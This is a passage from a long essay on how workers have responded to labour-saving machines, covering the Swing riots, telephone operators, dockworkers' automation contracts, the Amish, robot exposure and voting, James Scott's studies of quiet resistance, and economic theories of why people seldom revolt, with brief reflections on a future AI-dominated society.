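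Voth notes that most inventions since then have displaced a few percent of workers at a time, as automatic exchanges did with telephone operators. Threshing had occupied much of the rural workforce for months. The threshing machine took that work away within about two decades, in places with little other winter work, and created no skilled jobs for the men it replaced. The Swing riots are therefore a better guide to a sudden loss of work across a region than to the slow decline of one occupation.

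### What they gained

Breaking machines could raise wages quickly. Northumberland miners won a sizeable rise after burning pit machinery in the 1740s. In the 1720s weavers in the west of England broke into their employers' houses and cut up the cloth, and Parliament then approved an agreement that gave them most of what they wanted in return for a token apology. The threat alone could also deter wage cuts. In 1829 a leading colliery manager said he did not think owners could cut miners' wages in the north-east without risking the destruction of the mines.

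The Luddites did less well. Nottingham's employers restored the old rates in March 1811, but later agreements collapsed because some firms didn't keep them. Wages also rose in many places during the Swing riots, but Hobsbawm says labourers soon lost those gains. They had no lasting organisation, so employers could withdraw the rises once the crowds had gone home.

Workers had more success in delaying machines. Riots kept powered spinning machines out of most of Somerset until the late 1780s. After the Wiltshire croppers burned mills and barns in 1802, all but the most determined employers held off using cloth-finishing machines for several years. In Yorkshire, where armed guards and the army protected the big mills, the croppers failed to keep out the shearing frame. Raids could also drive work out of a town altogether, as when Heathcoat moved his lace-making to Devon.

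Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers of 1830 looked the most helpless but delayed machines the most. He wrote that threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale" after the riots. Many farmers had never been keen on them. Labour was cheap and the parish had to support anyone without work, so a machine could add to a farmer's local taxes much of what it saved him in wages. Small farmers disliked competing with the large ones who could afford machines, and in 1822 a Norfolk farmer had bribed men to break one. In 1830 some farmers put their machines outside for the crowd to destroy. Magistrates advised others to give theirs up, and Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, reprimanded the magistrates. A curate in Kent later told an official inquiry that local people said the riots and burnings had done the poor "a terrible deal of good".

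Caprettini and Voth once made the larger claim that the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in areas affected by the riots. They added it in a revision after January 2017, but it was gone from the abstract and conclusion of their December 2019 draft, and the published article leaves it out. A working-paper website lists the abstract with this claim under January 2017, but the abstract of the version they circulated that month doesn't mention a slowdown.

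The published article gives no reason. Space may be one, since the journal allows five tables and figures and the article has exactly five. But the evidence for a slowdown was also weaker than the rest. In the longer draft, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes at different distances from the nearest attack on a machine. Those at the average distance, 32 kilometres, later had about 42% more labour-saving farm machines and about a third more inventors than places where an attack had happened. They had no equivalent of the clay for this comparison, so places that rioted may have had some other reason to buy fewer machines, such as a surplus of cheap labour. They also counted machines by advertisements again, and a farmer who had seen his neighbour's barn burn might well have kept his machine but stopped advertising it. The riots probably delayed threshing machines for some years, as other accounts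 agree, but the claim about decades of lost invention is much less certain.

The riots may also have helped to change who could vote. During the Swing riots, between the elections of 1830 and 1831, Britain was arguing over whether to reform a Parliament elected by 344,000 voters. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. In their main estimates, each nearby riot raised support for the Whigs, the party of reform, by about half a percentage point in 1831. The new Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832.

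The rioters had mostly asked for wages and an end to threshing machines, so if they helped bring about reform, they did so largely by frightening people who already had the vote. Violence seems to have had less effect on members of Parliament. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved an earlier version of the bill by a single vote. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied how each member voted. They found that violence in towns had some influence, but they detected none from violence in the countryside. Peaceful campaigning, broad public support for reform and self-interest also mattered, since some members came from counties that stood to gain seats.

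The Act gave the vote to more middle-class men but to very few labourers, and most farm labourers didn't get it until 1884. In 1834 the reformed Parliament replaced the old system of poor relief with a harsher one built around the workhouse, partly because the riots had convinced many politicians that the old system was failing.

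## What did people do when a machine took their work and they did not riot?

Even in 1830, most parishes with a threshing machine had no riot, and since then workers who lost jobs to machines have rarely attacked the machines. Many found other work, often worse paid. Some made employers pay for the right to introduce the machines. Amish communities decide together which machines to allow. Some workers whose jobs were at risk from robots turned to radical politicians.

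### The telephone operators

In an American city in 1920, a telephone caller told an operator whom she wanted to reach, and the operator connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born women with jobs did this work. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. Connections became more complicated as the network grew, so the company began to install mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. It spent two or three years preparing an exchange, but the changeover took only minutes. The number of young operators in the city then fell by 50% to 80%.

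In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) followed about 27,000 telephone operators for ten years. Most women changed their names when they married, which makes them hard to trace between censuses, so the study used family trees that genealogists had posted online. Feigenbaum and Gross compared operators whose city switched to dial telephones with those whose city did not, and both groups with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

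The older operators did worst. Those aged 26 and over were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job ten years later if their city had switched to dial service. Among operators of all ages who were still working, those from cities that had switched were in occupations that paid about 5% less. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had found work elsewhere, such as in shops and offices, leaving 27 with no job. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and earned less than before.

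The next generation of young women did much better. In cities that switched to dial telephones, women aged 16 to 25 were as likely to have a job as before. More became secretaries and waitresses, though the youngest tended to become waitresses, which paid less than operating a switchboard. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, so Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for women who would otherwise have been operators. They found no fall in young women's wages, although their data could have missed a fall of up to 10%. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, however, where fewer employers were hiring, young women's employment did fall after the changeover.

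Telephone operators in New England showed they could fight when they struck for six days in April 1919 and won a pay rise. But in the early 1920s, before most cities switched to automatic dialling, company unions replaced the independent ones. Feigenbaum and Gross did not study why there was so little resistance, but their figures suggest some reasons. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so many had little reason to defend a job they expected to leave. AT&T also switched one city at a time, so operators across the country did not all lose their jobs at once. And the girls who would have become operators a few years later did not yet have jobs to defend.

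### What the dockworkers sold

Dockworkers had much more power, because a ship that can't unload costs its owner money every day. By the 1950s, those on the American West Coast had used it to build up rules that made work for them. The rules limited the weight of each load, set the size of each gang, and sometimes required men to unpack and repack cargo that had arrived ready to lift.

In October 1960 the union sold many of these rules. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could bring in labour-saving machines and no longer had to hire men they didn't need. In return, they promised not to overwork anyone and to pay 5 million dollars a year into a fund for five and a half years, which, with 1.5 million already collected, came to 29 million dollars. The fund paid for early retirement and guaranteed each man a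 minimum weekly income if new methods, rather than a slump in trade, cut his hours. If dockworkers struck in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to 13,650 dollars a day, about one day's contribution.

Only "fully registered" men could draw on the fund. Casual workers and anyone who joined later got nothing, so the workforce could shrink as the registered men retired. The deal didn't settle the matter for good. In 1971, when shipping containers were taking away much of the remaining work, the union demanded a full week's work or pay for its members and more control over container work. Its members struck for more than four months in all.

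The East Coast dockworkers, who belong to a different union, tried harder to keep machines out. Their president, Harold Daggett, showed a meeting a video claiming that automation had eliminated some 600 jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach, S&P Global reported. In October 2024 his members shut the container ports of the Atlantic and Gulf coasts for three days. It was their first coastwide strike since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Labor Notes put the number of strikers at 20,000, and Fortune (2025) put it at 45,000. They went back to work after being promised that top pay would rise from $39 to $63 an hour over six years, but without an agreement on automation.

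That came in January 2025, and nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract. The text that the employers' alliance, USMX, has published runs until September 2030 and includes these terms:

- Employers may not use container-handling equipment that is "devoid of human interaction", or remotely operated cranes for moving containers between ship and shore.
- They may install more of the partly automated cranes that stack containers in the yard. Each new crane needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.
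- An employer who wants other new technology that affects jobs must first negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, the question goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final.
- Shippers keep paying royalties, which date back to 1960, on containers that union members don't pack or unpack. The money goes to dockworkers' pay and health care.

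The Maritime Executive notes that until then the union had said it would not accept even partial automation. Under the contract, the union can delay a new machine and influence how many people work with it, but an arbitrator can overrule the union's objections.

Both unions got money, but the West Coast union had largely given up control over work methods in return, while the East Coast union kept some. They could win these terms because employers needed them. Labor Notes argues that employers want automation partly to make strikes less effective. If so, each machine a union accepts leaves it a little weaker in the next contract negotiations.

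### How the Amish decide

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people who live mostly in the United States, accept some technologies and forbid others. Each congregation of roughly 20 to 40 families has its own rules, called the *Ordnung*, which members reaffirm before communion twice a year. Often someone tries a new device and the neighbours watch what it does. If it causes trouble, the ministers discuss it, and the congregation may forbid it or allow it with conditions. Congregations a few miles apart can reach different decisions.

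The Amish mostly judge a device by whether it would weaken the community. Many groups let members hire a car and driver but not own a car, because owners would find it easy to work and shop far from their neighbours. A telephone may be allowed in a shed that several families share, but not in the kitchen. Many farmers run a tractor's engine beside the barn to power other machines, but use horses in the fields. Using horses keeps farms small and leaves plenty of work for the family, which would count as a cost in purely economic terms.

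The Amish also bargain over new technology. In the late 1960s, dairies in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, wanted farmers to store milk in refrigerated tanks. According to the sociologist Donald Kraybill, the bishops accepted the tanks as long as farmers ran them without mains electricity, and the dairies agreed not to collect milk on Sundays.

The Amish can choose like this because they own their farms and workshops. A warehouse packer can't, since the company decides what equipment to install. The Amish also depend on outsiders to buy their goods, drive them and treat them in hospital, and on a government that has exempted them from some laws, including the one that makes high school compulsory. Individuals have much less freedom within the community. Adults decide whether to be baptised, and roughly 85% of young people join. But a baptised member who keeps breaking the rules faces shunning,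 even by relatives.

### Robots and votes

Workers who lost out to industrial robots could vote, unlike most Luddites. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, examined whether American counties with more new robots moved towards Donald Trump in 2016. Nobody had counted robots by county, so they estimated each area's exposure from the number of robots each industry added nationally between 2011 and 2015 and the industries local people worked in. An area with many car workers would score high. They then compared these scores with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote from 2012 to 2016 in 3,108 counties.

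For each extra robot per thousand workers, the Republican share of the vote rose by an additional 2 percentage points. The figure falls to about half a point when counties are compared only with others in the same state and the estimate is adjusted for education, race, Chinese imports and other factors. But a local shock, such as a factory closure, could still have affected both robots and votes. Frey and colleagues therefore repeated the estimate using the industries each area had in 1980, long before any such shock, and got 1.3 points. On this last estimate, a county at the 75th percentile for new robots moved towards Trump by less than one point more than a county at the 25th, because exposure didn't vary much between most counties.

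They also calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won if robot numbers had hardly grown in those years. That conclusion is fragile because it depends on her winning Pennsylvania, which she does in their calculation by 0.01% of the vote. If the true effect were half a point, only Michigan would switch to Clinton and Trump would still win. In the strictest version of a second check, based on robot use in Europe, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

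County figures also can't show whether the people who lost work were the ones who changed their vote. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021) therefore studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job can be misleading because someone who would once have been a welder may now deliver parcels. So Anelli, Colantone and Stanig estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before automation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly the country was adopting robots.

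People more exposed on this measure supported the radical right more, even after adjusting for nativist attitudes and the effects of globalisation. PRI (2022) reports that support for the radical left also rose, but only about a third as much. The exposure is a prediction, and nobody checked whether a robot had replaced each person. Stanig told PsyPost that he suspects the decline of trade unions helps explain why people turned to the right, but said he and his colleagues had not yet tested this.

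Whatever its exact size, the effect was hardly a revolt against robots. Trump barely mentioned technology, and few of his voters probably saw his promise to bring back factory jobs as a promise to restrict machines. In an earlier working paper, Anelli and his colleagues also found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. Some may have voted in anger while expecting little to change.

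### Sharing the gains, or losing

Carl Benedikt Frey, who led the American study, argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that people accept machines when they share in the gains or lack the power to stop them. Britain's early factories are his main example of people lacking that power. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 14%, while working hours grew by 20%, so hourly pay fell. Workers rioted and the government sent troops. In twentieth-century America, by contrast, most people could move into better-paid jobs, and machines spread with little violence.

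| Group | Did they share the gains? | Could they stop the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Luddites | No | For a time in some places, until the army came |
| Telephone operators in post | Mostly no | Probably not, once they had lost their independent unions |
| Young women who came after them | Not directly, but other jobs grew | No |
| Registered West Coast dockworkers, 1960 | Yes, through the fund | Yes, for a while |
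| Casual West Coast dockworkers, 1960 | Not through the fund | Not by themselves |
| Amish | Yes, from the machines they admit | Yes, within their own communities |
| Workers exposed to robots | Many did not | They had votes, but little chance to vote on robots |

The registered dockworkers got a share because they could have stopped the machines. The casual men on the same docks had no such power, and the agreement left them out. People often obtain a share through power, so Frey's two conditions are not always alternatives.

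The telephone operators fit Frey's explanation less neatly. Frey and colleagues mention them among the people who lost jobs when most workers could move up, but Feigenbaum and Gross found that those already in the job tended to move down. AT&T didn't pass on its savings to callers either, and cited the cost of the new equipment to justify asking for higher charges. The next generation found work because other employers wanted them, which had little to do with the gains from dialling. The Amish are even harder for Frey to explain, since they turn down machines that would make them richer. People may care about who controls their work and what it does to their families, as well as about income.

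Workers exposed to robots had votes and, in many cases, no share of the gains, yet they made no serious attempt to stop the robots. That is a problem for the economist Wassily Leontief's remark that if horses could have voted, things might have gone differently for them on the farms. Perhaps the workers blamed something else, or no party offered them the choice. Colantone says in a Bocconi University article that firms with robots tend to be successful, so their profits could in principle pay for redistribution. But somebody would have to make the firms pay.

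Dockworkers with a good contract and workers who have been defeated may look equally calm until conditions change. Dockworkers reopen the dispute when their contract runs out. Defeated workers may take up another cause as soon as one offers some hope, as many handloom weavers did when they joined the Chartists, who campaigned from 1838 for working men to have the vote.

People who accept a change after defeat have adapted in the ordinary sense, but that doesn't show they agreed to it. When factories elsewhere destroyed Northamptonshire's worsted trade, many weavers became farm labourers on much lower pay. They got on with their lives, but unlike the East Coast dockworkers, who voted on their contract, they never had a vote on the change.

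The rulers of an AI-dominated society could share the gains by paying everyone a good income, and most people might welcome it. But if nobody could strike or vote to protect that income, it would depend on the rulers' goodwill, just as the freedom of Pettit's slave depends on his master's.

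## How does quiet resistance work, and does it change anything?

Workers who have lost a fight over a machine often go back to work and say no more about it. Some have given up, but others keep resisting by working slowly, pilfering or pretending not to understand. The political scientist James Scott argued that poor people have mostly defended themselves this way. His main evidence came from a Malaysian rice village where he lived between 1978 and 1980, just after a machine had replaced much of the work done by poor villagers.

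### Why people hide it

In *Weapons of the Weak*, Scott (1985) observed that peasant rebellions are rare and that governments crush most of them. When one succeeds, it tends to produce a stronger state that takes even more from the peasants. Historians nevertheless write mostly about rebellions, because officials recorded whatever alarmed them. A peasant who hides rice from the tax collector succeeds only if he stays out of those records.

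Many open acts of resistance have a hidden counterpart with much the same aim. Soldiers can desert instead of mutinying, and hungry people can pilfer from a granary instead of storming it. Scott explains in *Everyday Forms of Resistance* that the hidden version is safer partly because people can back out of it. A tenant who is late with his rent can apologise and pay. If he has announced that the land is rightfully his, he can't retreat so easily, and the landlord can't safely ignore him.

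In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he distinguished the "public transcript", what people say and do in front of the powerful, from the "hidden transcript", what they say out of their hearing. People in the Malaysian village addressed the richest man as "Pak Haji", a respectful title for someone who has made the pilgrimage to Mecca. Behind his back they called him "Kadir Ceti", after a caste of Indian moneylenders, because he had acquired much of his land from people who couldn't repay him. Sometimes a little of the hidden transcript showed in public. A poor villager might accept a rich man's invitation to a feast, as custom required, then eat quickly and leave.

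Some Marxists argued that the poor put up with inequality because the rich shape their beliefs. Scott, in *Everyday forms of peasant resistance*, replies that fear and the need to earn a living are enough to explain it. Hassan, a poor man whose wealthy employer had underpaid him, said he had kept quiet because he might need work from the man again. "I am angry in my heart," he added. This shows that Hassan's silence wasn't consent. It is weaker evidence about the villagers in general, since people complaining to a sympathetic foreigner may also adjust what they say to suit their listener.

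### The combine harvesters of Sedaka

The village, which he called Sedaka to protect its people, had 74 households. The poorer half owned 3% of the rice land, and many of them relied on wages from planting and harvesting other people's fields. In the early 1970s a new irrigation scheme let farmers grow two crops a year. For a few years almost everyone did better, and men who used to leave to find work between harvests could stay home.

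In 1975 labourers cut and threshed virtually all of the region's rice by hand. Businessmen began hiring out combine harvesters on a large scale in 1976, and by 1980 combines harvested about 80% of the crop. Income from work in the rice fields fell by nearly half. Scott recorded that Karim, who rented a small plot, had earned 300 to 400 Malaysian dollars a season from threshing and now earned about 100. He also recorded that Rosni, a widow with five children at home, cut rice with her eldest daughter, and together they made 350 dollars in the main season of 1978 and 70 in the irrigated season of 1979.

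The poor also lost sources of food and income other than wages. After a hand harvest, women and children from at least 14 families used to glean the grain left on the stalks, and one landless family collected enough to eat for much of the year. The combines ground up the stalks, so the family began following the machines and sifting out the grain they spilled on sharp turns. Some landlords dismissed their tenants and farmed the land themselves with hired machines.

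Sedaka had no riots or demonstrations, partly because the combines hurt only a minority of households. For more than half, the machines were a benefit or at worst a mixed blessing. Even a few of the smallest farmers hired one, because it freed them to earn wages elsewhere. The losers had neighbours and relatives who benefited. They also feared arrest, and some could find work in the cities.

Elsewhere on the plain, people smashed combines' engine parts at night, and one small group ordered a watchman out of his cab and burned the machine. Police never prosecuted anyone, because the neighbours claimed to know nothing. In one village, sabotage and threats kept the combines out for three seasons.

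In Sedaka, women tried hardest to stop the combine harvesters. They harvested in groups of six to nine, and the same groups transplanted the rice seedlings by hand, a job the combines couldn't do. Three of the village's five groups decided not to plant for farmers who had hired a combine, and the other two refused to take their place. Rather than announce a boycott, the women let it be known through go-betweens that they were unhappy. When planting began in 1977, they told the farmers concerned that they were busy and would come later. The excuse was believable because only about a dozen farmers had used the combine and there were plenty of other fields to plant.

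For more than two weeks these farmers watched their seedlings age while their neighbours' fields were planted. Then six of them, all with large farms by village standards, let it be known that they were arranging for labourers from outside. The women, afraid of losing the planting work for good, gave up the boycott and sent word that they would start within days. Three of the six farmers cancelled the outside labourers, but the other three brought them in anyway.

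Because the women had never declared a boycott, they never had to admit defeat and could go on working for the same farmers. But no organisation linked them to other villages. Scott notes that while they boycotted farmers at home, they took jobs elsewhere and sometimes unknowingly broke other women's boycotts.

### Gossip and stolen rice

The poor also attacked the reputations of farmers who used the combines, calling them stingy and arrogant. Five years after the machines arrived, five or six farmers still hired people for some or all of the harvest, saying their neighbours needed the work. Gossip probably influenced them, but it had little effect on anyone who didn't need the villagers' good opinion. Scott describes a landlord nicknamed Haji Broom, notorious for taking land from his debtors, who needed almost nothing from the poor and could ignore what they called him. But Razak, a poor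 man, lost work and faced public scorn because of his reputation for cheating.

Some of the poor stole rice. Over the main season of 1979–80, thieves took perhaps 20 to 25 sacks, mostly from fields where farmers had left them overnight. That was less than 1% of the harvest, but more than half the amount farmers gave away afterwards as *zakat*, the Islamic tithe. Two poor men joked that theft was *zakat* you collected for yourself. No farmer reported a theft to the police. Haji Kadir, the rich man with the moneylender's nickname, once recognised a man stealing a neighbour's sack and told nobody, because the thief had seen him too and might rob him next.

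None of this stopped the combines. Scott has "little doubt" that they would have spread faster without the resistance, and that the extra time was vital to families with no savings. He had no similar village without resistance to compare with Sedaka, so his claim about the delay is a judgement. In about five years, combines were bringing in more than four-fifths of the region's harvest, so in most places the delay can't have been long.

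### Going slow in the factory

Factory workers on piece rates had more success, at least in controlling their own pace. Many held back, although employers expected paying by the piece to make them work as fast as they could. Stanley Mathewson's *Restriction of Output among Unorganized Workers* (1931) reported 223 cases of workers holding back at 105 American workplaces. These workers had no union to organise a slowdown. They feared that managers would cut the rate if they earned too much and lay people off if they finished the work too soon. Some foremen helped them hide what they were doing.

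Workers enforced the limits on one another. In 1931 and 1932, researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne works near Chicago watched a group of men wire switches for telephone exchanges. The men shared an idea of a fair day's output, and anyone who went much beyond it could expect mockery or a punch on the arm.

The sociologist Donald Roy took a job as a drill operator in a machine shop in 1944 and kept a daily record of his own work for about ten months. His paper "Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop" (1952), which also appears in the French collection *Un sociologue à l'usine*, describes two ways workers held back output.

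- **On well-paid jobs**, the men stopped at about $1.25 an hour, or $10 for an eight-hour day. A workmate warned Roy that if he went higher, the company would time the job again and cut the price. If a job could bring in $2 an hour, for example, a man could reach his $10 in five hours and then idle for three.
- **On badly paid jobs**, hard work might earn barely more than the 85 cents an hour that the company guaranteed. The men slowed right down and took the 85 cents. They called this goldbricking.

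The men gave up some pay on the good jobs to protect the rate paid for every later piece. They could do this because the managers needed their output but didn't know how fast each job could be done. The engineers who timed the work had to find out by watching the men, who took care to look busy and slow.

The term "restriction" reflects the manager's view that workers should do as much work as possible. Tom Lupton, who worked for six months in each of two factories in 1955 and 1956, complained that earlier researchers had treated managers' goals as beyond question, according to Talking About Organizations.

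### Resistance, or just getting by?

If every act short of full obedience counts as resistance, almost everyone is resisting all the time, and the word no longer distinguishes resisters from anyone else. Gent (2024), in *The Everyday Resistance of Slacking Off at Work*, takes a broad view of resistance to management by software, but he repeats the sociologist Jamie Woodcock's warning against relabeling anything less than complete compliance as sabotage.

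Scott's definition of resistance is narrower. An act counts only if people in a subordinate class intend it to reduce what a class above them takes, such as rent, taxes or deference, or to press their own claims to things like work and charity. A labourer who steals from another poor man or outbids him for a tenancy isn't resisting, because he is surviving at that man's expense. The act doesn't have to succeed or involve more than one person.

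Whether an act counts as resistance then depends on intention, which people who resist in secret have good reason to hide. An eighteenth-century English poacher may have rejected the gentry's claim to own wild rabbits, but he also wanted food. The motive for the Sedaka thefts is also unclear. Only one of the farmers who lost sacks was known to be reluctant to hire combines, which suggests that the thieves were punishing the others for using them. But the farmers who used combines were mostly rich, and the rich had the most rice lying in their fields, so the thieves may have chosen them because there was more to steal.

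The villagers' response to the official tithe is better evidence. The state required farmers to hand over a tenth of their harvest, but they understated their acreage or delivered rice mixed with straw and stones, and the state received less than a fifth of what they legally owed. Scott (1987), in *Resistance without Protest and without Organization*, uses the case to argue that peasants can resist with no protest and hardly any organisation. Most villagers kept making voluntary gifts of rice to poor relatives, neighbours and harvest workers, so they were not simply trying to keep it for themselves. They objected to the tithe because businessmen were exempt and none of the rice had ever come back to the village's poor.

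Historians of American slavery raise a related objection. Gerald Mullin thought that field slaves' shirking and pilfering were at most token acts against slavery. Eugene Genovese argued that such acts generally implied that slaves had accommodated themselves to slavery, since they were protesting breaches of its usual terms. Scott answers that the poor and their masters are fighting over food, work and rent, so an act that feeds someone can still be resistance. He adds that people choose hidden methods because open ones would get them killed. If we count only open defiance, we are measuring how harsh the rulers are, and may conclude that the most frightened population is the most contented.

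I think that answer succeeds against Genovese, but it makes researchers depend on private evidence of what people want, and often there isn't any. The review *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice* still lists the difference between resistance and survival strategies as a question that needs more research.

### Does it help the system last?

Quiet resistance might even strengthen the people it is aimed at. A worker who has cheated his boss out of an hour may go home satisfied and never join a union. Shirking also gives employers an excuse to call the poor lazy, as Sedaka's rich did when they pointed to Razak, who took wages in advance and then didn't turn up. And hidden resisters leave the official rules unchallenged, as Scott concedes.

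The sociologist Michael Burawoy found some support for this worry when, thirty years after Roy, he happened to take a job in the same company's machine shop. *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) describes how workers made a game of reaching their quotas. The game made the shift pass faster and won them respect, but by playing it they accepted the rules under which managers set the quotas. These workers had a union and fairly secure jobs, however, and people with less to lose may enjoy the game less.

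In his 1990 book, Scott replied that private grumbling and small thefts are more likely to prepare people for open defiance than to replace it. People learn whom they can trust and how much they can get away with. If nobody punishes one poacher, others follow, until taking rabbits becomes something like a right. When power shifts, people may say publicly what they have long said at home. Some revolutions do look like this, but earlier grumbling is easy to find once a revolution has happened. To show that grumbling leads to revolt, researchers would also have to count the places where people grumbled for generations and never revolted.

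### Small acts that defeated a policy

Desertion shows most clearly how hidden acts can add up. One historian estimates that as many as 250,000 white Southerners deserted the Confederate army or avoided joining it during the American Civil War. Many were poor men who resented a law that exempted many planters' sons from service. In 1917, Russian soldiers left the front in huge numbers, often to get home in time to claim land. Few intended a revolution, but their desertion left the government without an army to stop one.

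Farmers under communist governments had few open ways to object. In Hungary, officials had lost track of 1.3 million acres by 1954, because a little land went unrecorded whenever a plot changed hands. In China, after the famine of 1959–61 killed tens of millions, villagers hid grain and under-reported harvests, often with the help of local leaders, and saved their effort for private work. Scott argues that by 1978 the state could extract no more grain without risking serious disorder, and that many of the reforms it then adopted only legalised what villagers were already doing.

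The economist Justin Yifu Lin later estimated that returning farming to households accounted for almost half of the growth in China's crop output between 1978 and 1984. That suggests collective farmers had been holding back a great deal of effort, but it doesn't prove they were resisting. Someone who works harder on a collective farm shares the extra grain with everybody else, so even a loyal communist might do less. The reforms also came only after Mao Zedong had died and leaders with different ideas had taken over.

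Soviet peasants used similar methods and suffered a catastrophe. By 1929 they were hiding grain, selling it privately and killing their livestock. Stalin, who described this as a "quiet" war against Soviet power, forced them onto collective farms, deported or executed those who refused, and seized grain even where people were starving. Millions died. The state won control of the harvest, but for decades farm workers did as little as they could in its fields and saved their effort for their private plots. Those plots covered about 3% of the farmland and produced roughly a quarter of the country's farm output, partly because families used them for valuable foods such as milk and vegetables. Quiet resistance helped make Soviet farming inefficient, but the collective farms lasted about sixty years.

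### What quiet resistance needs

These methods work when a ruler depends on people's effort and can't see everything they do. Roy's managers needed the drilled parts and couldn't tell an honest pace from a slow one. Generals need soldiers and can't catch every deserter. Neighbours also have to keep quiet, and using more force must do the ruler more harm than good. Malaysia's government could have prosecuted thousands of farmers over the tithe, but the ruling party wanted their votes. Stalin, by contrast, didn't need votes and was willing to let the people who grew his grain starve.

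In Sedaka, the combine weakened both conditions, and AI that did people's work and watched them closely might do the same on a larger scale. Farmers who hired a combine no longer needed harvesters, so workers could no longer resist by harvesting slowly. A sacked factory worker once told Scott that "the only thing worse than being exploited is not being exploited." The machine could also clear a whole field in a day, so no sacks were left out overnight to steal. The women kept some bargaining power as long as farmers needed them to transplant seedlings. But farmers began scattering seed instead, because a combine could easily harvest the uneven rice this produced, while a person with a sickle could not. By the main season of 1981–82, they were sowing nearly 40% of Sedaka's land that way.

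## Why do people who object to a power so seldom revolt?

In Sedaka, combine harvesters cut labourers' earnings from the rice fields by nearly half. The poor cursed the farmers who hired the machines, but they did not revolt. People with a grievance usually don't. About three-quarters of the English parishes with a recorded threshing machine had no riot between 1830 and 1832, and governments that most of their people dislike often last for decades. To explain this, many economists and sociologists since the 1960s have looked at what each person stands to gain or lose by joining a revolt, rather than assuming that people aren't yet angry enough.

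### Anger alone

In 1962 the American political scientist James Davies argued that revolutions are most likely when years of improvement end in a sharp downturn. People come to expect life to keep getting better, so when it gets worse, a gap opens between what they expect and what they have. The theory is called the J-curve because a graph of their fortunes looks like an upside-down J. One of his examples was Russia, where the tsar freed the serfs in 1861 and industry grew for decades before political repression and then the First World War disappointed people's hopes.

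Ted Gurr generalized the idea in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). He defined "relative deprivation" as the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. A packer who expected to become a supervisor but sees software take over that work may feel more deprived than someone who never had a job. Gurr thought this feeling was the main source of political violence, though he also considered whether people thought violence was justified and how strong the government's forces were.

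These theories help to explain why the poorest people are rarely the first to revolt, but they predict revolts badly. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between hardship and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. Snyder and Tilly judged hardship from figures such as prices and industrial output, so they could have missed resentment with other causes. But the American economy also rose and fell steeply between the 1920s and the 1930s, and Americans elected a new president rather than revolting.

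### What one person can change

The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a group may fail to act even when all its members want the same thing. If everyone will enjoy a benefit whether or not they helped to win it, each person does best by leaving the work to others. Economists call this free riding. Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, applied the idea to uprisings. In simplified form, a person gains by joining only if

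Δp × G + R > C

Here Δp is how much her joining raises the chance of success, and G is what success would be worth to her. R is any reward she gets only by taking part, and C is the burden of taking part, including the risk of injury or prison.

Suppose Ruth, the warehouse packer, would value the end of automated rule at $50,000. If she joins a national uprising, she might raise its chance of success by one in a million, so her contribution is worth 5 cents to her. She would lose a day's pay of $100 and run a one in a thousand risk of a prison sentence that she would pay $200,000 to avoid, which brings the total cost to $300. Even if she valued the end of automated rule a hundred times as much, her contribution would be worth only $5.

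Anger therefore makes very little difference to this calculation, unless people find taking part satisfying in itself. In *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, Apolte (2016) finds gaps in Tullock's reasoning but agrees with one of its main implications, that nobody can derive a consistent link between how deprived a population is and how likely it is to overthrow its rulers.

Organisers can try to increase the personal reward for taking part in a revolt. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) describes three ways to do this. A movement can teach its members to value taking part for its own sake, pay them, or reserve the gains of victory for those who fought. The Viet Minh, the communist-led movement that fought French rule in Vietnam, gave land to peasants who cooperated. The party disapproved of private farms, but a senior official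 admitted that it would have risked losing the peasants' support if it had stopped breaking up estates. Peasants who had received land went out of their way to warn the rebels when French soldiers were near, rather than leaving it to a neighbour. These methods can serve any cause. The organisers of the Rwandan genocide in 1994 used similar rewards, including cash, loot and the hope of getting their victims' land.

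Reserving the gains of a revolt for those who take part motivates people best when a small group can win. If the rich in a district own property worth $60,000 and fighting would ruin 40% of it, $36,000 would be left to share. A hundred rebels would get $360 each, but nine hundred would get only $40. If joining costs each rebel the equivalent of $50, rebels would gain from the small revolt and lose from the large one. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, concludes that revolts of this kind are feasible only when a fairly small part of the population is enough to win, and that only this small part would benefit. The incentive also fails when the winners can't withhold the gains from others. A rebel army can refuse land to people who stayed at home, but if an uprising wins a general right to have a person review a computer's decision, those who stayed at home get it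 too.

Free riding explains why people stay quiet, but the same reasoning predicts that hardly anyone would vote, and hundreds of millions of people do. Free riding also doesn't explain how a population can stay quiet for decades and then fill the streets within a month, as East Germans did in 1989. In Ruth's calculation her risk is fixed, but it actually depends on how many other people are already protesting.

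### A crowd of one hundred

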